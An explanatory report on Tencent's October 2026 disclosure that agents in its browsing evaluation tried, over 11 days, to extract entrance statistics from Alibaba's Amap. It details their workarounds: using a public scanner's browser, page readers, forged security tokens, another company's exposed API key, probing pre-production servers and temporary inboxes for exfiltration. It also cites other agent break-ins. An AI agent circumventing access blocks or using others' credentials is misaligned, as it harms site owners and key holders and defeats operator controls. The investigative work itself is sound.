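# Tencent's disclosure of unintended web browsing by AI agents, October 2026

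## What happened in October 2026, in outline?

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese technology company Tencent confirmed that AI agents it used to test other companies' language models had browsed the web in ways it did not intend. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser or a code runner, that takes many steps by itself to finish a task. Two days earlier a volunteer research group, the Swarmchasers, had published an investigation of agents running on Tencent Cloud. Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026), in *We found a Chinese fleet*, counted more than 2,600 attempts by these agents to extract data from Amap, a map service owned by Tencent's rival Alibaba, between 28 September and 8 October. The agents were trying to answer everyday questions, such as which entrance of a zoo most people navigate to. When Amap blocked them, they tried workarounds, most of which failed.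 The case appears to be the first in which a major Chinese company has acknowledged rogue actions by AI agents, as The Straits Times reported in *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026).

The Swarmchasers found the agents still running and made the matter public before Tencent did, in a preliminary report on 4 October. The press had the story by 7 October, when the website Tom's Hardware published *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* (Downing, 2026), nine days before Tencent's public statement. It is unclear when Tencent learned of the problem, since the Swarmchasers did not warn the company before they published. The agents belonged to an evaluation project. Tencent's statement named no consumer product, and the agents have no known link to WeChat or any other consumer app.

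### Agents and browsing evaluations

A chatbot without tools answers from what it learned in training. An agent works in a loop in which the model reads the task, chooses an action (such as opening a page or running code), receives the result and chooses again, until it gives an answer or runs out of time. The person in charge sets the goal and the model decides how to reach it, which is most of what makes agents useful. It also means that a blocked page need not end the attempt, because the model can respond to the refusal by choosing another action, and can arrive at a workaround that nobody wrote into its instructions.

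*研究报告称大批AI智能体“盯上”高德地图* (岳, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, reports that a person close to Tencent told the Swarmchasers the agents came from a temporary browsing evaluation project. A browsing evaluation tests how well a model answers questions by searching and reading live websites. The project tested third-party models, meaning here models from outside Tencent's own Hunyuan family.

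The Swarmchasers reconstructed the questions from the programs the agents had written, without seeing the original wording. The usual question was roughly which entrance most Amap users navigating to a given place go to, and what share of them do so. The places included Chengdu Zoo, Chaoyang Park in Beijing, the Guangdong Museum and the Wuhan Botanical Garden. For Chengdu Zoo, the answer was the north gate, with 71%. Amap was probably not the only subject of the test. *论人情世故，腾讯这批闯祸的Agent上大分了*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 (TMTPost), mentions traces of a task from 30 September involving a cancer statistics website.

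Another article from the same outlet, 钛媒体's *为了查“公园哪个门人最多”，一批腾讯AI智能体，在高德上折腾了11天* (2026), offers a plausible reconstruction of why someone would test a model on zoo gates. The page shows an exact percentage, so an answer is easy to mark right or wrong. Only Amap has the number, so a model can hardly recall it from training or find it through a search engine. The test therefore measures whether the model can get to Amap's own page or data service. Having current data seems to have mattered less, since some of the agents' programs accepted saved copies of a page that were 30 days old. Each run looked up a single place, and the whole set covered 216 places, which looks much more like a list of exam questions than an effort to copy a map.

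Evaluators could avoid live websites by testing models on saved copies of the relevant pages. They would then lose part of what they want to measure, because a useful agent has to cope with the login screens, broken pages and checks against automated visitors on real sites. However, those sites belong to other people, who have not agreed to take part in a test.

### The sandbox, and Amap's protections

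An agent usually runs the code it writes before anyone has read it. Evaluators therefore put the agent in a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what the code can reach. If the code deletes files or goes into an endless loop, the damage stays inside the sandbox and the operator can start again from a clean copy.

The sandbox for a browsing evaluation cannot be completely closed, because the test needs the web. A common compromise, which Tencent used, is to route all traffic through a proxy, a server that the operator controls. One of the agents told the Swarmchasers that it ran in a restricted Tencent sandbox with no direct connection to the public internet. 钛媒体 adds that the agents used the operator's proxy throughout and that there is no evidence that they broke through the sandbox. So this was not an escape, unlike some other incidents of 2026. The proxy allowed more access than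 it appeared to, because an agent that may request ordinary web pages may also request pages from a service that opens other websites on its behalf. Several such services are free and public.

The other barrier was Amap's anti-bot protection, a set of checks that many websites use to turn away automated visitors. Programs can request pages far faster than people can, which puts a load on a site's servers, and they can copy a whole database that took years to build. The data Amap has to protect includes the entrance figures, which come from its users' combined journeys. Amap also draws on navigation behaviour to rank shops and restaurants, and it says nobody can pay to enter that ranking. It does let AI agents use its spatial data, including more than 80 million places, but through tools it has recently begun to provide for them.

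钛媒体 describes three layers in Amap's checks:

- a session cookie, which is a small file that the browser picks up on an earlier page;
- a security token, which code on the page computes on the spot;
- a captcha, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, if the traffic still looks automated.

A person using an ordinary browser passes the first two checks without noticing them and can read the percentage on the page. The agents instead visited Amap with a set of software tools, which the checks blocked.

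### What urlquery.net, temporary inboxes and API keys are for

Much of the agents' activity ran through urlquery.net, a public security service. People normally use it to check suspicious links without opening them on their own computers. They submit an address, and urlquery.net opens it in its own browser and publishes a record with the page's title, a screenshot and a list of the network requests the page made. The service was useful to the agents because it gave them a real browser outside the sandbox. Because the records are public, a group of outsiders could study agents inside a company's evaluation without access to that company's systems.

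A browser on somebody else's server leaves its results on that server, so the agents needed a place to collect them. They used temporary inboxes, among other means. A temporary inbox is a disposable web address, unrelated to email, that stores whatever is sent to it. Software developers use them to check that a program is sending the right data. FintecDaily's *腾讯云被曝出现智能体越界事件，偷偷爬了高德11天* (2026) reports that the Swarmchasers could still inspect 17 of the agents' inboxes on 5 October, and that servers on Tencent Cloud had created all of them.

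Amap also offers an API (application programming interface), which lets programs request data directly instead of reading a web page. A developer who signs up receives an API key, a code that gives the developer's programs access and identifies the developer to Amap, which can then count requests, enforce a quota and send a bill. Some keys are meant to be visible in a web page, while others are paired with a security code that Amap recommends developers keep on their own servers. Developers sometimes accidentally publish keys and security codes with their software, and anyone who finds them can make requests in the developer's name. Some of the agents made requests using a key and security code that one company had exposed in a public code repository.

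### The companies

Tencent owns WeChat and QQ, two of China's main messaging services, and runs Tencent Cloud. Its AI unit and the family of models the unit develops are both called Hunyuan. Reuters counts the unit among China's leading model developers, but it gained that standing fairly recently. In July, 陈 (2026) wrote in *腾讯AI，翻身了吗？* that people had often left Tencent out of the first tier of Chinese AI, and treated the release of its Hy3 model on 6 July as its return to that tier. Tencent released a preview of the next model, Hy4, at the end of August.

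The October statement is easy to misread because "Hunyuan" refers to both a Tencent unit and a set of AI models. The unit, Tencent Hunyuan, issued the statement and denied that the activity came from the models. The person close to Tencent also distinguished the team that ran the evaluation from the team that builds the Hunyuan models.

Alibaba, best known for online shopping, competes with Tencent in AI and many other areas. Its map and navigation service, Amap, known in Chinese as Gaode, is roughly the Chinese counterpart of Google Maps. It has nearly 1 billion monthly users, according to figures Alibaba cites from the research firm QuestMobile. Both companies want their AI assistants to handle everyday errands. Alibaba's Qwen app added such functions in January 2026, and Tencent began limited tests of an assistant inside WeChat in June. Tencent said its review found no evidence of deliberate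 targeting, although the rivalry makes it natural to suspect that Tencent was after a competitor's data. 钛媒体, which describes the rivalry at length, also warns against assuming intent. Alibaba declined to comment to Reuters.

### Timeline

Clock times are in UTC. Beijing is eight hours ahead, so some of these events fall on the following day there.

- 28 September: At 20:57 the agents make the first request to Amap that the Swarmchasers have on record.
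- 3 October: The future investigators meet at a hackathon organised by AI Digest and Grove Research, and begin to analyse traffic on urlquery.net.
- 4 October: Amap turns out to be the site that urlquery.net scanned most often that day. The team publishes a preliminary report while the agents are still running.
- 7 October: Agents write to a service that the Swarmchasers set up to attract them. The exchange runs until at least 23:57.
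- 8 October: The Swarmchasers record the agents' last activity.
- 14 October: The Swarmchasers publish their full report.
- 16 October: Tencent Hunyuan confirms the unintended browsing in a post on X.

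## What did Tencent disclose, and what did it leave unsaid?

Tencent Hunyuan posted a statement of only a few sentences on X on 16 October. In the Chinese version published by 钛媒体, Tencent said the activity came from evaluations of third-party models, not from Tencent Hunyuan. It said some agents had browsed the web in unintended ways during those evaluations, but a review had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination. It also said it took the findings very seriously and was strengthening its network access controls and monitoring of agents. Tencent did not name Amap, Alibaba or the Swarmchasers, and it did not dispute any of the researchers' figures.

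Amir (2026) uses the English wording of the central admission as a headline, *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior*. Chinese outlets translated the post, and their versions differ in substance. In the Beijing News, 韦 (2026), *智能体试图绕过限制访问高德地图信息？*, reports Hunyuan as saying that the activity came from evaluations of third-party models and not from Tencent Cloud, which would deny that Tencent's servers were involved at all. "Tencent Cloud" is probably a slip, since other outlets have "Hunyuan" in that place. 凤凰网科技's *腾讯云声明* (2026) attributes the statement to Tencent Cloud and reports that the company called the incident an accident, a word that does not appear in 钛媒体's text. 信報's headline, *失控AI智能體丨騰訊:平台第三方AI智能體出現非預期行為*, refers to third-party agents on Tencent's platform, which sounds as if a customer's agents had misbehaved, but the article describes agents for evaluating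 third-party models.

### What each claim amounts to

The post settled, for practical purposes, that the agents were Tencent's own. In it, Tencent described the evaluations, reported the results of a review and promised better monitoring of the agents, which would be an odd response to a customer's activity. The question had been open because cloud companies rent servers to other people, so activity on Tencent Cloud could have come from a customer. FintecDaily made this point on 15 October, warning that the evidence so far did not prove that Tencent operated the agents.

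Tencent also called the project an evaluation, which 钛媒体 contrasts with training. In training, a developer rewards a model for good results, so a workaround that produces the right answer becomes more likely next time, whereas an evaluation only measures what the model does. If Tencent's description is right, the models already tended to look for ways round a block before the project began. 钛媒体 then guesses that Tencent was really testing its sandbox, on the grounds that the models were not Tencent's own and that Hunyuan increasingly needs sandboxes in which agents can practise safely. Those grounds are weak, because a company that builds models has ordinary reasons to test how well other companies' models browse.

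Tencent called the browsing "unintended", a mild and broad word that could describe either reading a saved copy of a page through another website or sending requests with another company's key. It did not specify which of these was unintended. It also did not describe the limits it had set for the agents, so it is unclear whether they ignored an instruction or never had one. The phrase "some agents" implies that others browsed as planned, but Tencent did not give a proportion.

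Tencent had a reason to deny that its Hunyuan models were the source. The sandbox's name begins with "hy", Hunyuan's usual prefix, and Eicher and colleagues judged the sandbox consistent with Hunyuan's infrastructure. This evidence would not conflict with the denial if an evaluation team had borrowed another team's sandbox, but Tencent did not explain the sandbox's apparent connection to Hunyuan.

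Neither Tencent nor the Swarmchasers found evidence of coordination. "Deliberate targeting" is harder to interpret. Answering the questions required figures that only Amap has, so whoever wrote them had chosen Amap as the place to look. Tencent presumably meant that nobody set out to attack Amap, and 钛媒体's translation, "deliberate targeted attack", fits that reading. Tencent did not say who carried out the review or what they examined.

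The remedies Tencent promised, network access controls and monitoring, address the operator's side of the problem. Access controls determine which sites the sandbox can reach. Tencent could, for example, block public services that open other websites on a visitor's behalf, though new ones are easy to find. A list of approved sites would be stricter but would make the test less realistic. Monitoring would help with whatever the controls miss, if somebody can stop a run when an alarm goes off. Tencent gave no details or dates for either measure. It also announced no change to its instructions to agents about sites that refuse them access, which might be the easiest fix.

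### The two unnamed accounts

Two accounts from anonymous sources appeared before the post. One came from a person close to Tencent, who spoke to the Swarmchasers. 观察者网's *腾讯云上的智能体，被曝“越狱”2600余次探测高德地图* (2026) describes this person as having direct knowledge of the matter. The other came from a National Business Daily source, whom 岳 quoted on the evening of 15 October. The two sources could be the same person.

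| | Person close to Tencent (by 14 October) | National Business Daily's source (15 October) | Tencent Hunyuan's post (16 October) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The project | Temporary test of how third-party models browse and answer questions | Confirmed the general account | Evaluation of third-party models |
| Link to Hunyuan | Separate team, no Hunyuan models | Not addressed | Denied |
| The agents' behaviour | No evidence of coordinated action against a particular platform | Nothing beyond normal behaviour | Some unintended browsing; no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination |
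| Intrusion into outside systems | No evidence found | No attempt to attack or hack | Not addressed |
| What followed | The project has ended | Not addressed | Stronger access controls and monitoring |

National Business Daily's source said that the agents were simply trying every possible way to finish the task. Less than a day later, Tencent called some of the same activity unintended. Both descriptions can be true, because agents normally look for another way in even when their operator would rather they stopped. But the source offered reassurance that the behavior was normal, and Tencent did not repeat it. Tencent would have had little reason to tighten its controls if it had seen nothing out of the ordinary.

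Tencent also did not repeat the source's claim that the agents never attempted to hack anything. Whether that is true depends on what counts as hacking, because some agents used another company's exposed credentials.

The account from the person close to Tencent is better supported. The post matches it on the purpose of the project, the denial about Hunyuan and the lack of coordination, which makes its other details, about the separate team and the end of the project, more credible. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because both accounts may draw on the same internal review.

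The post does not include this person's statement that the review found no intrusion into outside systems. The omission is not strong evidence of an intrusion. According to 观察者网, the researchers themselves found no evidence that the agents had entered Amap's internal systems, but they could not determine whether Alibaba's pre-production servers had returned valid responses to the agents' requests. Tencent is better placed to find out because the agents' traffic went through its proxy, and any logs it kept may show how the servers responded.

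### What Tencent left out

Tencent did not name any of the models. Their developers therefore have no public confirmation that the problem involves their models, and outsiders cannot check whether the many agents that identified themselves as Anthropic's Claude were actually running on it.

Tencent also did not give the number of agents. FintecDaily reports a peak of 14 working at the same time. The Taiwanese news agency 中央社's article *中國人工智慧加入「失控」大軍 騰訊AI被指越界操作* (2026) mentions a dozen or so agents in all, which probably reflects the peak. The test had 216 places and each run looked up one, which implies at least 216 runs.

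Tencent also did not say who, if anyone, was monitoring the evaluation. FintecDaily reports that nobody monitored it in real time, but gives no source. This is plausible, since the activity went on for 11 days and some agents asked a stranger's service for help. Tencent's promise to strengthen monitoring suggests that some existed, but it could have been anything from live alerts to logs that nobody read.

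Tencent did not claim to have noticed the problem before outsiders did. According to Slashdot's *Researchers Are Tracking a Chinese AI 'Agent Fleet'* (2026), TechCrunch reported on 5 October, before Tom's Hardware covered the story, that the agents were apparently running on Tencent infrastructure. The agents remained active until 8 October, perhaps because the reports had not reached the right people at Tencent or because the company needed a few days to work out which team was responsible. It may also have known and let the test finish. Tencent would have had good reason to mention catching the problem itself, so its silence is weak evidence that it did not detect it early.

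It is also unclear why the activity stopped. FintecDaily reports in the same article that the agents were probably shut down when testing finished and that the project ended after the exposure. 岳 and 观察者网 report only that it has ended. If Tencent stopped the agents because of the reports, that was its first corrective step, about four days after the preliminary report. But the agents may have just reached the end of their questions, in which case nobody intervened.

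Tencent also did not say whether it had told Alibaba. Amap may already have known, since its systems were blocking the requests. A warning would have been more useful to the company whose key and security code the agents had found, because the company could have replaced them. Tencent did not mention this company or urlquery.net.

Other companies have disclosed more about their incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. 钛媒体 names the test and reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages, that OpenAI's security monitoring raised its first alarm on 19 July, and that the activity was linked to Hugging Face the next day. It also reports that, in an incident at Anthropic, a configuration error left a supposedly offline test connected to the internet and 15 systems installed a malicious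 package. Those cases did more harm and called for fuller accounts, but Tencent could have included a test name, a number of agents and a date of detection in an equally short post.

### The questions the Swarmchasers sent

Before publishing their full report, the Swarmchasers sent Tencent questions about where the agents came from. 观察者网 notes that they had received no formal reply when the report came out. Eicher and colleagues included the questions in an appendix.

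The answer came from the person close to Tencent, whose account 岳 describes as a response to the research team. Whether Tencent authorised it is unknown. An unofficial answer like this gets a company's version of events into a report without committing the company to it. Two days later, Tencent gave part of that version under its own name, in a public post that was not a reply to the list. On 18 October, 韦's article in The Beijing News still reported only the same few claims.

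### Why Reuters called it a first

Tencent's acknowledgement appeared to be the first by a major Chinese company, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The earlier known cases were American. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, Reuters mentions a fake homicide tip that an Anthropic agent submitted, and 岳 adds that Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems without authorisation. Eicher and colleagues also found that all the public cases of such agent fleets attributed to a lab involved American labs.

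Reuters's claim is only about acknowledgement. Chinese models had already attracted attention for their behaviour in tests. In August, National Business Daily ran a headline about Kimi K3 going to GitHub, a site for sharing code, to copy answers, and asked whether the model or the test was at fault. Central News Agency (中央社), citing the Hong Kong newspaper Ming Pao, calls the Tencent case the first AI loss of control to involve a Chinese technology giant. That is harder to establish, because companies may not have disclosed other incidents.

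Reuters also connected the disclosure with research showing that Chinese AI agents can misrepresent their identity, conceal failures and try to get round testing controls. Tencent's post alone does not support that connection. The company acknowledged the agents were part of its evaluation, but "third-party" could refer to a Chinese model or a foreign one.

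## What did the agents do, and did they get the data?

The agents usually did not get the data. Their questions concerned more than 200 places, but 钛媒体 reports only five runs that obtained the share of visitors going to each entrance. All five used a page reader, a service that fetches a web page and turns it into plain text. The many other attempts included asking a public scanner to open Amap's page and sending requests with another company's API key.

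### Chengdu Zoo, from start to finish

The question about Chengdu Zoo was which entrance most Amap users navigate to and what share of them choose it. Anyone who opens Amap's page for the zoo in an ordinary browser can see the percentages.

An agent that requests the same page with its own tools runs into Amap's anti-bot checks. It often gets only the frame of the page, with a "no data" notice or a login screen in place of the figures. FintecDaily adds that the sandbox's network limits kept the agents from reaching Amap's data service directly. Those limits were probably imposed by the proxy that carried the agents' traffic.

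Agents in this position often turned to urlquery.net, which loads pages in a real browser. That usually wasn't enough either, probably because the scanner's browser had no earlier visit to the site to build on and nobody was there to solve a captcha.

One run got the zoo's figures, on 4 October. A page reader supplied a cached copy of the zoo's page as text, and a program running in urlquery.net's browser passed it on. According to the page, 71% of users went to the north gate, 23% to the east gate and 6% to the south-east gate.

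Several days later, agents were still asking the Swarmchasers' decoy service about Chengdu Zoo. Evaluators often put the same question to several models, or to one model several times, so these requests may have come from new runs. The figures from 4 October may also never have reached the agent that had looked for them.

### The other questions, and the pace of the work

The places also included the Summer Palace in Beijing, the panda base in Chengdu and at least one hospital. Not every question was about shares. One agent told the Swarmchasers it was checking how many entrance labels Amap shows for a scenic spot, and later reported six.

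*We found a Chinese agent fleet*, the Swarmchasers' preliminary report (Perez, Elasky and colleagues, 2026), describes the activity day by day. The first 20 scans on urlquery.net, on the evening of 28 September, all concerned the Summer Palace. Over the next five days the agents worked on at most nine places a day, and on 2 October they made no scans. On 4 October they made 1,810 scans covering 213 places. This looks like a few trial runs followed by the full test, although Tencent has not confirmed that.

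The agents may have started more than two hours before the first scan. The Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, began capturing Amap's pages for the same places at 18:37 UTC on 28 September. An archive is another way to reach a blocked page, so this may have been the first workaround.

On 4 October, four to eight runs were usually active at once, with a peak of 14. In the busiest hour they covered 51 places. Even if all 14 runs were active throughout that hour, they averaged only about a quarter of an hour per place, counting just the work that left public traces. The agents averaged eight or nine scans per place that day. 岳 reports that the researchers considered this pattern of querying one place repeatedly with changing methods typical of AI agents.

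The scans stopped at 04:11 UTC on 5 October and resumed at 12:00, mostly for places that the agents had already tried, though four were new. 钛媒体 gives a total of 216 places, which is probably a little low, because FintecDaily gives the same number for the period up to 4 October. Adding the four new places would put the final total at about 220.

### Borrowing a public scanner's browser

The agents used urlquery.net in two main ways. They asked it to open an Amap page directly, or they had it open a page containing a program they had written, which then tried to get the data. The results came back in page titles, in the addresses the program requested, or through temporary inboxes. One inbox reached its limit of 50 requests on 5 October, and the agents then created new ones. They also began using file-sharing pages and a notification service.

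The earliest scans, all 20 on the evening of 28 September, were direct. Perez and colleagues put some later scans in a category called "carrier", which appears to mean that the submitted address carried a program. These made up 6 of 115 submissions on the evening of 30 September and 13 of 25 on the afternoon of 1 October. Each run may have started with the direct method and moved on when it failed, and the later runs may have used different models, so the trend does not necessarily mean that the agents were learning as a group.

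urlquery.net did run the agents' programs in its browser, which let them try other workarounds from there. The published figures for most of those workarounds are counts of urlquery.net's scan reports or of programs submitted to it. One scan can therefore be counted under several workarounds, so adding the figures together would count some attempts more than once.

### Trying to obtain or imitate security tokens

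The Swarmchasers decoded 426 of the agents' programs. About 190 of them (45%) mention Alibaba's anti-bot library, which helps its websites distinguish human visitors from bots. Security tokens appear in 182.

It is hard to say how many of these programs tried to defeat the protections, because a program can mention the library just to check whether a page has loaded it, and many programs probably mention both the library and the tokens. But some clearly went further. 钛媒体 describes programs that captured tokens generated by Amap's page, called Alibaba's own scripts to make new ones, or tried to replace the function that makes them.

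Amap rejected the tokens that the agents made, and the researchers found no evidence that any such attempt succeeded. These tokens often depend on the visit in which the page computed them, so a token that an agent copied or made itself would be of little use.

This was the agents' most direct attempt to defeat Amap's checks. It also appears in the records far more often than the use of exposed keys, so an account that focuses on the keys is misleading about how the agents spent their time.

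### Fetching pages through readers and translators

The agents also tried to get around blocks by fetching pages through other services, including page readers, a remote browser service and a service that translates whole web pages. The request then reaches Amap from the service's servers rather than from the agent. If a page reader already has a saved copy, it can return that without contacting Amap.

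Page readers produced all five known sets of entrance shares. But on 4 October, according to 钛媒体, the agents called the working reader only 14 times, for seven places. They made 1,810 scans that day, so the best method in the public record accounted for less than 1% of the attempts. Many of the programs dealt instead with tokens that Amap would not accept.

The agents did not communicate with each other, which would explain this. An agent that found a working method had no known way to pass it on, so each run had to discover it again.

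However, some methods spread. After the pause on 5 October, the first new program was almost a copy of one that had produced an answer the day before. Perez and colleagues found other programs that reappeared for different places, in each case after urlquery.net had published the original. Programs for Beijing Wildlife Park also sent their results to an inbox that the agents had already used. Two agents could write similar code independently, but they are very unlikely to choose the same inbox address by chance. An agent probably found the earlier program in the public records and reused it, or a run from the day before had resumed. The three remaining answers arrived between 13:51 UTC on 5 October and 02:00 the next morning.

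### Using API keys exposed in public code

Seven scan reports contain credentials for Amap's API. 钛媒体 gives details of three requests, all about Lizhi Park, which used three different sets of credentials:

| Where the credentials came from | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Amap's own public web key | The quota had run out |
| A tutorial from 2022 | Amap refused the request |
| A company's key and security code, exposed in public code | Amap returned place details, photos and entrance positions |

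The last request got real data, but apparently not what the question called for. The positions of a park's entrances do not show how many people go to each one, and none of the five known sets of shares came from an API key.

The seven reports account for only about one in 400 of the attempts, but they matter because the working credentials belonged to a company with no known connection to the test. The researchers could not find out who paid for the requests, or whether the task allowed the agents to use keys they found online. An instruction to use only public information, for instance, would not clearly rule out using the key, since anyone could read it.

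### Probing development and pre-production addresses

Companies usually test changes to a website on separate servers before releasing them. These development and pre-production servers can have weaker protections than the public site, so a visitor blocked by the public site may try them instead.

In 57 scan reports, the agents' programs tried to reach such servers at Alibaba. The reports cover four named servers and 30 places. Each run dealt with one place, so the attempts must have come from at least 30 runs, not from one unusual agent. Some of those runs may have reused a program that was already public.

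观察者网 reports that searches of public network information could turn up some of the addresses, so the agents did not need inside knowledge to find those. One host's name resolved to an address in a range that Alibaba uses internally. Such addresses normally work only from inside a company's network, so requests to that host from urlquery.net's browser probably never reached it.

It is unclear what happened to the other requests. The records contain no response from any of the four hosts, which is some evidence that the requests failed.

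### What the published counts mean

The press has reported several totals, which can look contradictory. They measure different things over different periods.

| Figure | What it counts | Period, from 28 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,048 | Scans about particular places | To 4 October |
| 2,599 | Submissions to urlquery.net involving Amap's domains | To 5 October |
| At least 35,300 | Network requests to Amap | To 5 October |
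| More than 2,600 | Attempts to extract data | To 8 October |
| 2,818 | Attempts to retrieve data | To 8 October |

The lowest figure comes from FintecDaily and matches the sum of the daily numbers in the preliminary report. The count of 2,599 covers one more day and is broader, because it includes every submission involving Amap's domains, whether or not it concerned a particular place. For 30 September alone, the broader method gives 150 submissions and the narrower one 144.

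Ordinary users of urlquery.net probably contributed very little to these totals. Perez and colleagues found one scan of an Amap place on 25 August and no more until 28 September.

The Reuters report in The Straits Times gives a figure of 2,818, which fits well with the earlier figure of 2,599. If both count submissions, the agents made another 219 between the earlier cut-off and 8 October, after the rush of 4 October. Eicher and colleagues wrote "more than 2,600" for the same 11 days. That is consistent with 2,818 but would be an odd way to round it, so their figure probably comes from a slightly earlier or narrower count.

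None of these is a number of agents or of questions. One agent working on one place could make many submissions.

The much larger figure of 35,300 is the number of network requests. When a browser opens a page, it requests the page itself, then makes a separate request for each file the page uses, such as scripts, images and pieces of the map. The scripts can make further requests. One submission to urlquery.net can therefore produce dozens of requests to Amap without the agent doing anything more.

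The first 20 scans of the Summer Palace produced 1,833 requests, or about 92 each. On the evening of 30 September, 115 submissions produced 1,429 requests, or about 12 each. The number per submission may have dropped because a blank or blocked page loads far fewer files than a working map. Over the whole period to 5 October, submissions averaged about 14 requests each.

The headline figure of about 35,000 requests does not mean that the agents made 35,000 separate decisions to try to get Amap's data. FintecDaily gives the figure as the total for all 11 days, but the count stopped on 5 October.

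All these figures probably understate the agents' activity, because some of the records expire and the counts of submissions cover only what passed through urlquery.net. Those counts would miss a request that an agent sent to Amap or to a page reader through Tencent's proxy alone. Tencent's and Amap's logs could provide a fuller count.

### How often the attempts succeeded

钛媒体 gives the results for a sample of 2,372 scan reports from the period up to 17:42 UTC on 4 October:

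- 45% ended on an empty Amap page, with a "no data" notice or a login screen.
- 24% ended on a blank page.
- 13% ended on a page that the agents had written themselves.
- 5% ended on a captcha.

Almost three quarters of the sample were empty pages, blank pages or captchas, which look like failures. The agents' own pages are harder to classify, because a program could send its results elsewhere and leave nothing on the screen. The remaining 13% fits none of these categories.

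Another published figure is 1,676 successful responses, but 钛媒体 notes that many of these were captcha pages. "Successful" means only that the server returned a standard code for a request it had handled normally, and it can send that code with a captcha as well as with a map.

It is also uncertain whether the 1,676 successful answers are out of the 35,300 requests, as 钛媒体 presents them, or out of the 2,599 submissions. The second is more likely, because successful answers never outnumber submissions in the preliminary report's table for the early days. On the evening of 28 September, for example, there were 18 successful answers, 20 submissions and 1,833 requests. The success rate would then be 64% rather than under 5%, which would mean that Amap's servers usually answered, but seldom with the figures.

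The runs that did get entrance shares obtained the following:

| Place | Date (UTC) | Figures obtained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chengdu Zoo | 4 October | North gate 71%, east gate 23%, south-east gate 6% |
| Global Center, Chengdu | Probably 4 October | Ground-level car park 40%, main gate 26% |
| Beijing Wildlife Park | 5 October | Main gate 26% |
| World Park, Beijing | 5 October | East gate 41%, south gate 25% |
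| Shanghai Museum | 6 October | East building entrance 53%, north gate 39% |

The list combines the account by Perez and colleagues with FintecDaily's figures. The preliminary report's timeline mentions a second place on 4 October without naming it, and the Global Center is the only place on FintecDaily's list that fits. The Shanghai Museum run had no label or inbox linking it to the others, so the researchers could only infer that it came from the fleet.

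One of the two 钛媒体 articles appears to place all five successes on 4 October. The preliminary report places two on that day and three on 5 and 6 October, which is probably correct.

Five answers for about 220 places is a little over 2%, but this is not a reliable estimate of the agents' success rate on the test, because the public records may overrepresent agents that were having trouble. An agent that got the figures directly from a page reader had no need to use urlquery.net, and would have left no scan for outsiders to find.

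At least one attempt outside the list appears to have succeeded. FintecDaily describes an agent that asked the decoy service about Mochou Lake Park, waited 45 minutes without an answer, and then found the data on its own in a cached page.

### Did the agents get past Amap's protections?

Eicher and colleagues write that the agents tried, "sometimes successfully", to bypass anti-bot protections, but Reuters reports in The Straits Times that the Swarmchasers found no evidence that the agents breached Amap's main anti-bot safeguards. Both statements can be correct, because an agent can get protected data without defeating the protection.

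In the Chengdu Zoo case, the agent's program got the figures from the page reader's copy of the page, so it did not have to present Amap with a valid token or solve its captcha. This bypassed the protections in the sense that an automated visitor obtained data that Amap's checks would otherwise have blocked it from getting. The checks themselves still worked, and agents that tried to get through them with captured or homemade tokens apparently failed.

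The request with the company's exposed key was a similar bypass. Amap's API normally answers requests that include a valid key and security code, and it answered this one. The agent used somebody else's credentials but did not need to break the system that checked them.

"Bypassed" is a fair word for a few of the attempts, but the evidence does not support "breached" for any of them. The difference affects what Amap could do, since a stronger captcha would not remove a copy of a page that another service already holds.

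### Did any agent finish its task?

An answer in a scan report shows that a program obtained the figures, but the agent still had to collect them, pick out the right number and give it as its final answer. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, the researchers could not determine whether an agent had read its result or completed its task.

While looking for signs of coordination, Perez and colleagues found no case of an agent reading back an inbox. This is only weak evidence that the results went unread, because an agent could have opened its inbox through Tencent's proxy, or read urlquery.net's public report, without leaving a trace visible to outsiders.

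On 7 October, the agent counting entrance labels told the Swarmchasers that their figure matched what it had found through another channel and that its task was complete. This is the most direct evidence that any agent finished its task, but it is only the agent's own claim, and outsiders have not seen the answer it submitted to the evaluation.

It is also unclear what the unsuccessful agents submitted. They may have reported that they could not find the figure, or they may have guessed. Even a number copied correctly from Amap might have been marked wrong, because the shares can change as people travel. Tencent has not published the answers it used for marking.

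## How were the agents found and traced to Tencent?

A group of volunteers noticed the agents by counting which websites came up most often in urlquery.net's public records. They then followed the agents' temporary inboxes back to servers on Tencent Cloud. By 14 October they had good evidence that the agents ran in a sandbox belonging to Tencent, but they relied largely on an anonymous source for the claim that Tencent itself was running the agents.

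### The Swarmchasers

The Swarmchasers, a group on the chat service Discord, grew out of a hunt for traces of AI agents in September 2026. Early that month, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used a German wiki as a message board. Within hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher and a member of the group, was sharing other sites where agents had posted, as Axios reported in *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. He had given the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for similar traces, such as odd user names and repeated phrases. The group soon counted at least 14 websites with likely agent activity, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class.

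Most of those finds consisted of only a few posts. The volunteers could not connect most of the sites to any company, because they could read what an agent had written but not see who was running it.

The preliminary report on the Tencent agents had eight authors. The lead authors were Alecto Irene Perez and Ethan Elasky, the chief executive of Palaestra Research, an AI safety non-profit. Frank, who gives only one name, also belongs to Palaestra. Jonathan Elsworth Eicher listed his affiliation as Antimemetic AI, while 岳 describes him as a co-founder of the Antimemetics Institute, another AI safety non-profit. Rowan Howard-Jones, Joshua David, Tazik Shahjahan and a contributor called ConcurrentSquared listed no affiliation. Eicher, Elasky and Howard-Jones led the full report ten days later, which had the same authors except David.

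Two of the authors are effectively anonymous. This matters less than it would for a report based on confidential documents, because much of the evidence came from public web pages, which other people could check while the records were still available.

### Why anyone was looking at urlquery.net

Ten days before the discovery, the research organisation Transluce had shown that urlquery.net's records could reveal AI agent activity. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, found that agents had been using the scanner to get round limits on their web access since at least 6 March. They linked some of this activity to OpenAI, released tens of thousands of the records and encouraged others to keep looking.

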